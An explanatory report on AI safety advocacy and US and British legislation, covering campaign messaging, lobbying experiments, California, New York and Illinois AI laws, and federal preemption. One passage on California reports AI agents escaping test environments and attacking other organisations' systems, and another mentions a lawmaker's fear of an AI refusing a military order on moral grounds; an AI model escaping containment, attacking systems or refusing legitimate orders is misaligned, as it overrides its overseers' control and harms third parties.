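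On this measure, ControlAI was much slower than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, and about as fast as Zero Hour, which had only one or two people working on Parliament. But the Big Ask had more than 100 allied organisations and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. The People's Pledge began with public opinion and much of the press on its side. When ControlAI started, few politicians had heard of superintelligence, and only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI's record looks good for a new issue, but the claim that it was exceptionally fast depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures.

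Not every signature came from a briefing. About 48.5% of the politicians who were briefed and had not already given their support went on to sign. Even if all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with such politicians, they would have produced about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 probably came by other routes, such as email. Politicians who agree to a briefing are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, so the group may persuade a smaller share of the many it has not yet met.

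### What a signature proves

Politicians who sign the statement publicly link their names to the risk of extinction, which is a stronger signal than a polite meeting, but they do not necessarily want a ban. They are calling for regulation that the government had already promised, and supporters of the statement want different things from it. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in British AI as well as recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

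Support seems to shrink as the request gets more specific. Stan reported that more than 70 MPs and peers signed the September 2026 letter asking the prime minister to back a ban. By May of that year, 93 at Westminster had signed the general statement, though the two lists may contain different people. The amendment in March had only 11 backers, but campaigners often seek just a few sponsors.

In Britain, access to ministers matters more than the number of supporters in Parliament, because the government decides which bills pass. According to lgonza's comparison, official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies or others who favour the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is a normal part of a minister's job, and ControlAI aimed mainly at backbenchers. Even so, a campaign can win a hundred supporters in Parliament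 while reaching few of the people who decide whether a bill passes.

### Frank or moderate?

Advocates have to decide how bluntly to describe the danger and how much to ask for. The Center for AI Policy spoke openly about catastrophe but asked for compulsory audits. ControlAI mentioned extinction in its first statement but asked only for the promised regulation. It pressed for a ban once it had supporters. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates should be bold about both.

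In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners notice when an advocate seems ashamed of a belief, and that they become suspicious when someone warns that everyone could die and then asks for annual reports. He describes a dinner at which the other guests told an elected official only about modest worries, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more afraid of superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

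Soares also cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to comment, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. The book did lead to some legislative work. According to *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Representative Brad Sherman's office, Sherman consulted Soares on a bill, though the bill's title suggests a much smaller step than a ban.

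Before California's SB 1047 failed, Soares advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and propose tougher rules. One drafter later concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares thinks politicians such as Ted Cruz, who warned that regulation would help China, never understood that the drafters were worried about extinction. He accepts that the bill's failure fits both explanations.

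Green-Lowe's experience is more direct evidence for making modest demands. When his staff raised a ban or pause with congressional aides, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but offices that heard about audits invited them back to see more senior people. Two reports that Congress produced on AI mentioned existential risk only in footnotes dismissing it. His experience may be out of date, however, because it ended in 2025. By September 2026, politicians in both countries were introducing bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

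In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 members of the public and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

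Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments with 3,467 people in Britain. Environmental damage did most to make people willing to act and extinction did least, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports index scores of 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses and 14 for extinction. It recommends organising the public around local and immediate harms and leaving experts to write the rules.

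These studies tested members of the public, while the same essay praises ControlAI for persuading parliamentarians with the extinction argument. The findings are compatible because an adviser with 45 minutes can explain how AI works, show who signed the warnings and answer objections, which a leaflet can't do. A group could reasonably talk about extinction in private briefings and about children or jobs when it asks voters to write to their representatives. The essay also cites experiments with 10,800 people in which stories about existential risk did not reduce concern about present harms, so the two messages need not compete.

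The groups also disagree about how to keep both parties' support. ControlAI gives every politician the same message. García Martínez expected large differences between the parties but found that a politician's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or worked on environmental problems. She warns that a group that changes its story for each audience will lose politicians' trust when they compare what they were told. The Center for AI Policy kept the same account of the danger but redrafted its bill to attract Republicans. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends stressing different harms to different audiences, because a parent and a farmer have different worries.

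Members of Congress raise different concerns about AI. At a House roundtable in April 2026, one Democrat worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, while one Republican feared that an AI system might refuse a military order on moral grounds (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). An advocate could honestly discuss either concern without changing the underlying argument.

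ControlAI's approach has won support across parties in Britain, but it is too early to know whether it will in the United States. The group calls its work there strictly non-partisan. Mondaq names two sponsors of the American ban, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who both sit with the Democrats.

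## Does outside advice change what legislators do?

Independent groups can count the politicians they have briefed, but a count doesn't show what those politicians would have done anyway. ControlAI, for example, has no comparison group of similar MPs it didn't brief. Groups tend to approach people who are likely to agree with them, which makes briefings look more effective than they are. If a group concentrates on doubtful legislators instead, its briefings can look useless even when they work. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, describe both problems in research on political donations. They cite a review in which more than 75% of the studies were inconclusive or found the opposite of what most people expect.

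Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing at random which politicians receive the advice. If the two groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the advice is the likely cause. Researchers have run a few such experiments, mostly in local and state government.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

The most encouraging result comes from a Brazilian experiment reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor described trials of such letters, including one in Peru where simple letters had raised compliance by 10%, and gave the mayors a short written summary to take home.

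Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of those in the comparison group used reminders. A mayor's attendance at the session made a municipality 10.3 percentage points more likely to use them. The effect was about the same whether the researchers used the mayors' answers or those of their tax officials.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a plausible range from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised the use of reminders by roughly four points.

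In a second experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then saw the result of a real trial. On average they moved their estimates towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to larger studies and did not seem to resist findings that contradicted their views.

So politicians can learn from research and act on it. But the letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor has considerable power to adopt a policy alone. A senator who is convinced that AI models need testing still has to win over dozens of colleagues. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

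### Briefings by staff and by lobbyists

The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran a similar test on legislators, which he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He worked for a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest, in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random from 16. The briefings raised the share of legislators who cosponsored a bill by about five percentage points, an increase of 60%.

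Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) then tested whether lobbyists could do the same. *The Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments. The first took place in the same legislature and again covered 16 bills to help military veterans. A disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues briefed some legislators in person, while a member of the caucus's staff gave others the same information. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges in a Northern state emailed legislators about education funding, and the researchers counted supportive tweets.

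| Who gave the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Caucus staffer, 2016 | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Head of a college association, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0 (0) |

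None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The advocate's result is the most informative, because he knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him. His figures suggest that a gain of more than about three points is unlikely.

Camp and colleagues conclude that the staffer persuaded legislators, but their evidence is weak. The staffer's briefings happened to include two bills that were already popular. Once the researchers adjusted for this, a ten-point gap shrank to four points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Zelizer's earlier experiment is better evidence that briefings from an insider work.

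The email experiments were a weaker test of outside advice than they seem. In 2016 and 2017 the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, and only the one-page research sheet was assigned at random. In 2018 the comparison group received nothing, but nobody in either group tweeted. All four experiments also took place when the bills were largely written. Camp and colleagues suggest that expertise may matter more while members are still drafting a bill or a committee is considering amendments.

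They also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one, phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbying a legislator's aide over dinner raised the legislator's public support by 12 points, but lobbying the aide in the capitol building had no such effect.

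A briefing can also affect legislators who did not attend. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, reports that legislators take cues from one another. If so, simple comparisons between briefed and unbriefed members may understate a briefing's effect, because some unbriefed members copy their colleagues. The finding also suggests that an outside group should value a respected legislator's public support above another group's endorsement. The effect of group endorsements is hard to judge from bill records alone, because groups like to endorse bills that are likely to pass, and those bills would probably do better even if endorsements had no effect.

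### What donors get

A group needs a meeting before it can brief anyone, and Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get meetings more easily. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, asking them to meet local supporters of a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters had given money to political campaigns. CREDO Action described them as donors in a random third of the emails and as constituents in the rest.

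Just under half the offices in each group offered a meeting with somebody. But eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5%) provided a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain because the numbers are so small.

The experiment provides little evidence about votes. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of them had never answered the request for a meeting.

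Donors may not have an advantage everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that officials favoured donors (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). But the law generally obliges officials to answer records requests, so they have less discretion over them than congressional offices have over who meets a member of Congress.

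*Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that legislators short of time and staff favour visitors who bring either electoral support or useful information. Research groups that are charities can't donate to candidates, so they can offer only information.

### Helping allies or persuading opponents

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explain the effect of that information differently in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Lobbyists often lobby legislators who already agree with them, whereas they would focus on opponents and undecided members if lobbying were mainly persuasion. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists are subsidising these allies' work with time and expertise. Allies can't work on every subject they care about, and free research and drafting let them do more on the lobbyist's subject even though their opinions haven't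 changed.

In a simplified version of the theory, a member's staff have *T* hours a year for new bills, and the member assigns a share *a* of those hours to AI bills. Each bill takes *c* hours of work, and an outside group that offers ready-made bill text saves the office *s* of those hours. The office can then produce *aT*/(*c* − *s*) AI bills a year.

As an invented example, suppose the office has 300 hours a year (*T*), spends 10% of them on AI (*a*) and needs 120 hours to produce a bill (*c*). Without help, a bill takes four years. If the group saves the office 90 of those 120 hours, it can produce a bill every year. To achieve the same result by persuasion alone, the group would have to convince the member to raise AI's share of the office's time from 10% to 40%. A member with no interest in AI gives it no time, so even reducing the hours needed for a bill to zero would achieve nothing.

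The two theories lead to different advice.

| Question | If lobbying is a subsidy | If lobbying is persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should the group approach? | Sympathetic members who are short of time | Undecided members and mild opponents |
| What does bill text achieve? | Allies introduce more bills, or better ones | Little, unless it removes an objection |
| What should the group prepare? | Drafts, research and lists of possible cosponsors | Evidence that a sceptic would accept |
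| How should it measure success? | By the work that allies complete | By the positions that members change |

The size of the subsidy depends on how much work the text saves. Congress has its own drafting lawyers, so bill text alone may save an office little. An outside group probably saves it more work by developing the policy, answering objections and finding cosponsors. Staff also have to check anything an outsider gives them, and if they don't trust the group, checking its text could take as long as writing their own.

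The Center for AI Policy's experience fits the subsidy theory, since the three offices that accepted its edits were already writing AI bills. The lobbyists' failure in Camp and colleagues' experiments also fits, though legislators may simply ignore most of the requests they receive. None of these experiments tests the theory directly, because none offered legislators help with drafting.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, model legislation will produce more bills but few extra votes. That is a serious limit in a Senate where Democrats will need at least four Republicans to end debate. A group can partly overcome this limit by looking for Republicans who are mildly interested in AI safety but too busy to work on it. It can also help an ally persuade colleagues, who may trust another legislator more than a lobbyist.

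Camp and colleagues cite theoretical work in which persuasion is more likely to succeed when a legislator can check a lobbyist's claims or expects to deal with the lobbyist again. They also cite an older model in which legislators largely ignore advice from anyone whose aims they consider extreme. A group that wants to ban superintelligence may therefore have more trouble persuading a sceptic than one that wants incident reports, even if both present the same facts.

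### The advantage of existing policy

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington and found that policy usually stayed the same. The side with more resources did not reliably win. One reason they give is that existing policy already favours groups that were powerful in the past, so those groups often only need to prevent change.

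The study is observational and covers issues that had already attracted lobbyists. It still gives a more realistic starting point than the experiments, most of which measured a small step such as a meeting, a cosponsorship or a tweet. Groups usually fail to get a bill through Congress in two years, so such a failure is little evidence of whether a group's work was good.

### Which party uses research?

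Advocates who rely on scientific evidence may also reach one party more than the other. In 2025 Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang compared how often each American party's policy documents cite scientific papers. They used about 49,000 congressional committee documents and 191,000 documents from 121 ideological think tanks, according to The Journalist's Resource.

After accounting for differences between years and between committees, documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees (quoted in IFLScience, *Dramatic differences exist in how Republicans and Democrats use science when policymaking*). The gap was much wider among think tanks, where those on the Democratic side cited science about five times as often as those on the Republican side (KRCU Public Radio, 2025).

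The parties also cite mostly different papers. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* reports that in a follow-up covering nearly 200,000 papers, only 6.7% were cited by both parties. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) finds that these shared papers are unusually influential. An AI group could look for such papers when preparing a briefing for both parties.

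A citation is weak evidence of influence, because staff may add references to support a decision that a member has already made, and a member may learn from a study without citing it. The results show that the parties document their arguments differently, but not that Republicans ignore evidence explained to them in person.

### Experiments and surveys on AI

The experiment closest to the work of AI safety groups measured legislative offices' attention rather than legislators' votes. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar about AI.

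*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition.

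Legislators who click on a message may not agree with it. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story about an AI disaster might likewise get an advocate a meeting but make the legislator less willing to back the bill.

Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more with the emails, although the subsidy theory suggests that busy offices with few staff should want help the most. The finding can still fit the theory, because staff have to spend time on a linked fact sheet before it saves them any. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more, so advocates may have an advantage when a subject is new.

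*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the same researchers' follow-up survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed on methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal regulation. Across both parties, 45% would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

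The survey also asked whom legislators should listen to. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But both parties, on average, ranked academics and think tanks second out of seven kinds of adviser on ethical and social questions, and third on security and competitiveness. That is good news for independent bodies with expertise. However, only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and those who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The survey ended in early 2022, before most politicians had used a chatbot.

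Jacobson and colleagues also traced four state AI laws from 2019 to 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the bill would prevent racial bias. When opponents disputed this, the sponsor dropped the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to make its workings public. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

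Academic witnesses may have helped a Colorado AI bill win more Republican votes than one passed a year earlier. In 2021, insurers opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for that bill. However, it restricted police and schools instead of the insurance industry, which could also explain the difference.

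There is little newer evidence. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a June 2023 YouGov poll in which 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk change what legislators do.

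### Applying the results to AI safety

The Brazilian result probably applies best to officials who can adopt an inexpensive measure on their own. A British minister deciding whether to publish testing guidance, or an American agency designing an incident form, is in a similar position to the mayors. A licensing system for frontier models is expensive and contested, and it needs a majority. The experiment gives little reason to think that a 45-minute briefing would produce that majority.

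The evidence also differs. Hjort and colleagues could show mayors several trials in which reminder letters had worked. Advocates of AI safety can show laboratory tests and incident reports, but nobody can run repeated trials of a law meant to prevent a catastrophe. A legislator who wants proof that the law would work is therefore harder to satisfy, and the adviser's reputation probably matters more.

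Polls may be a poor substitute for such proof. Most of the public wants AI regulation, but *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) reports another field experiment in which most state legislators had no interest in learning what the public thought. Messages from a legislator's own constituents may work better than a national survey.

The experiments look too optimistic for cases where advisers face rich opponents. Nobody else was lobbying on the veterans' bills in Camp and colleagues' first experiment, and no industry opposes the taxpayer letters. AI companies are well funded and already have access. OpenAI had its most expensive quarter of lobbying yet in early 2026, according to Axios (2026). Industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 in AI meetings at Britain's technology department, according to lgonza's calculation. Companies can also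 give their own allies research and bill text. Baumgartner found that the richer side often loses, but a company that opposes a federal safety law usually only has to prevent change.

The effect of advice is hard to measure because there are so few legislators. Suppose 16% of them would cosponsor an AI bill without a briefing, about the same as in the veterans experiment, and 21% would with one. A standard trial would need about 940 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Congress has only 535 members, so a trial there could reliably detect only effects of about ten percentage points or more. Testing several bills at once, as Zelizer did, would help, but so few bills become law that no trial in Congress could use passage as its measure of success.

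State legislatures are a better place to test the subsidy theory directly, because they have more than 7,300 members between them. A group that gets more requests for drafting help than it can meet could choose at random which sympathetic offices to help first, then compare the bills those offices introduce with the bills from offices still waiting.

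## Where can a proposal go when the national legislature stalls?

A proposal that stalls in Congress can go to state legislatures, some of which have already passed AI safety rules that Congress has not. Independent bodies can also try to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, press the president for an executive order or voluntary commitments, or help write a technical standard.

| Route | Speed | Legal force | Durability |
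|---|---|---|---|
| State law | About 8 to 18 months for recent California laws | Binding, usually with fines | Lasts until the state repeals it or Congress preempts it |
| Must-pass bill | Up to a year, with a fixed deadline | Binding, but mostly on government agencies | Legal duties usually last until repeal, funding for a year |
| Executive action and voluntary commitments | Days to months | Orders bind agencies, but companies mostly choose whether to take part | A president can end it at any time |
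| Technical standard | Often years | None until a law, contract or court relies on it | Can outlast governments, but needs regular revision |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Independent groups sponsored California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that proposed or promotes it. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits and build a "kill switch" to shut their models down, and it would have clarified their liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

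Several of the largest developers opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower bill, although his objection had seemed to favour a broader one.

After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group whose draft report closely echoed the principles of SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), even though one of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against the bill. The final version followed in June 2025.

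Wiener had introduced SB 53 that February, mainly to protect whistleblowers, and in July he expanded it into a safety bill. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Wiener had already given up SB 1047's liability rules, and he ended one message announcing the new text with "No liability." The new text also left out SB 1047's kill switch.

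That summer's text still required a yearly independent audit and let the state's attorney general update the definition of a covered developer, but neither provision survived. A September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the late amendments as a response to "opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

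SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets almost no standard for how good the framework must be. According to Bullock, xAI complies with a document that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms.

### New York and Illinois

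The New York legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training and barred them from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Few start-ups spend anything like $100 million on training, but the Chamber of Progress called the bill an "eviction notice" for them. Jack Clark of Anthropic thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* also reports that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, claimed Andreessen Horowitz was phoning New York's members of Congress to turn them against it.

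Hochul's version became law that December without the ban on releasing high-risk models, the compulsory outside evaluation or the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included. CSIS blames "fierce opposition" for the loss of the evaluations and thinks industry pressure probably led to the ban's removal. New York adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million but gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

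In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which copies most of SB 53 but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Their support may explain why Illinois kept the audits.

The Illinois law may still produce weak audits. Developers choose and pay their own auditors. These auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist yet for AI, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing companies as little trouble as possible.

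### California regulates the auditors

California's next safety law, SB 813, started in 2025 as a bill sponsored by Fathom, a charity that says it takes no corporate donations. The original text offered developers immunity from civil claims if a private body had certified the AI system that caused the harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By July 2026, amendments had removed the immunity, and the bill instead allowed a court to consider an audit as evidence but not to treat it as conclusive.

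At that stage the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. Encode, a safety group, complained that the governor would appoint too many of the members, so the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, gave two of the appointments to legislative leaders. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law instead put the state's Government Operations Agency in charge, according to McNerney's office.

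California's SB 813 waited more than seven months in the Senate before passing there in January 2026, but both chambers approved the final text on one day in August, the Assembly by 67–6 and the Senate by 39–0 (LegiScan's *CA SB813*). Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September together with AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work.

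Neither law requires developers to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. Business groups had argued that AI auditing lacked standards and qualified auditors, an objection the new laws partly address. But the groups made that argument in a letter opposing AB 1405 itself, so better standards alone may not persuade them to accept compulsory audits.

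The next day Newsom signed a bill that does require audits, but only to check whether companion chatbots are safe for children (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026)).

By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. On 18 September Newsom brought forward some deadlines in the two auditing laws by about a year and asked state agencies to recommend stronger rules. Their report, published in November, proposed restoring much of SB 1047. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and show that they could shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

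The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting the state limit the use of AI in designing AI. It suggests officials could assign auditors to companies. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

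Under the proposal, a shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

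### Why the modest bills passed

CSIS compared six state bills in an analysis that runs to June 2026. The strictest failed, while several that mostly required what leading companies already did became law. None of the newer bills included a kill switch. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because other states moved towards it once it was law.

This is a small sample, and the states copied from each other, so the bills are not independent tests of what can pass. The Illinois law suggests that opposition from large developers affects a bill's chances more than its strictness does. Audit requirements failed in two states where industry resisted them and passed in Illinois, where two leading developers supported the bill.

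In Krehbiel's model, a weak law can block a stronger one. Groups that accept a weak law anyway can take some hope from California, where Newsom was promoting a kill switch two years after vetoing a bill that included one. But it took a series of cyberattacks to change his position, and the legislature has not yet voted on the new proposals.

### Can Congress override the states?

In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They put it in a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so the Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, opposed it. So did 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, according to Transformer's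 *The moratorium fight continues*. Supporters offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, telling the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states", as quoted by Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By June 2026 the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

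That month Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that offered the states' defenders a compromise. Congress would create federal reporting and audit duties, but for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still regulate the use of AI and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) predicts the clause would most affect the California, New York and Illinois safety laws.

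The draft could reach further, because many laws affect both development and use. Bullock thinks courts would probably consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. He cites a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which states could not regulate. By the same reasoning, a child safety rule for chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would override a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data.

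By December 2026, the main federal proposals no longer contained this bargain. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Preemption could still return during negotiations, since a federal law will probably need Republican votes and Obernolte has long wanted to override state laws.

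### One national rule or several state rules?

The best argument for a national rule is that only the federal government could enforce a demanding one. Bullock expects advanced AI to need complex regulation, possibly within two years, and thinks state governments lack the staff, money and legal authority for it. Federal agencies would also need time to build expertise, so he wants Congress to start early. Under the Great American AI Act, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks and license their auditors. These powers would fix weaknesses in both the California and Illinois laws.

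Companies also want to avoid conflicting rules. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that Ohio, Connecticut and California were developing different approaches to AI verification, with ideas of best practice that might be technically incompatible. The concern is reasonable for audit standards but weaker for the main safety laws, because the states have copied so much from one another. A company that complies with SB 53 has already done much of what New York requires.

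The copying also weakens the usual argument for state experiments, since legislators learn little about which rule works best from near-identical laws. They can learn more from the remaining differences. In a few years, officials could compare Illinois, where audits are compulsory, with California, where they are still voluntary, though both states would be overseeing the same few companies.

The case for leaving states free to act depends more on speed. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and Congress has borrowed from state laws. Parts of the Great American AI Act repeat SB 53 almost word for word. In November's elections, Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

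Bullock supports most of the draft's federal safety rules but thinks its preemption clause would make the draft harmful overall. He worries mainly that the clause would block laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI may be more dangerous. He would consider it a reasonable compromise for Congress to replace each state safety rule with an equivalent federal one and leave other state laws alone. A federal minimum that states can exceed avoids freezing the rules too early, but companies may have to follow several sets of rules.

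### Must-pass bills

A measure attached to a must-pass bill doesn't need its own floor time or its own 60 votes to end debate. In December 2025, Congress passed a defence authorisation bill that included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A year later, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, members of both parties wanted to use the next defence authorisation bill to tighten export controls on AI chips.

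The subject of the larger bill limits what an independent body can ask for. A defence bill is a natural place for a rule on testing military AI or securing chips. A general licensing system for developers would be harder to include, because the committees that normally handle commerce would probably object.

Negotiators can also drop a provision that threatens the rest of the bill. This happened to the 2025 moratorium, although it was in a budget bill that Congress did not have to renew each year. Senators removed the moratorium and passed the rest. This helps opponents of a measure, who only have to make it more trouble than it is worth.

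Spending bills can pay for safety work without creating new duties for companies. The Senate's homeland security proposal for 2027 would provide at least $5 million for security testing with AI and for checks on AI systems in civilian agencies, according to MeriTalk. Most such funding has to be renewed each year, so a group that wins it has to seek it again the next year.

### Executive orders and voluntary commitments

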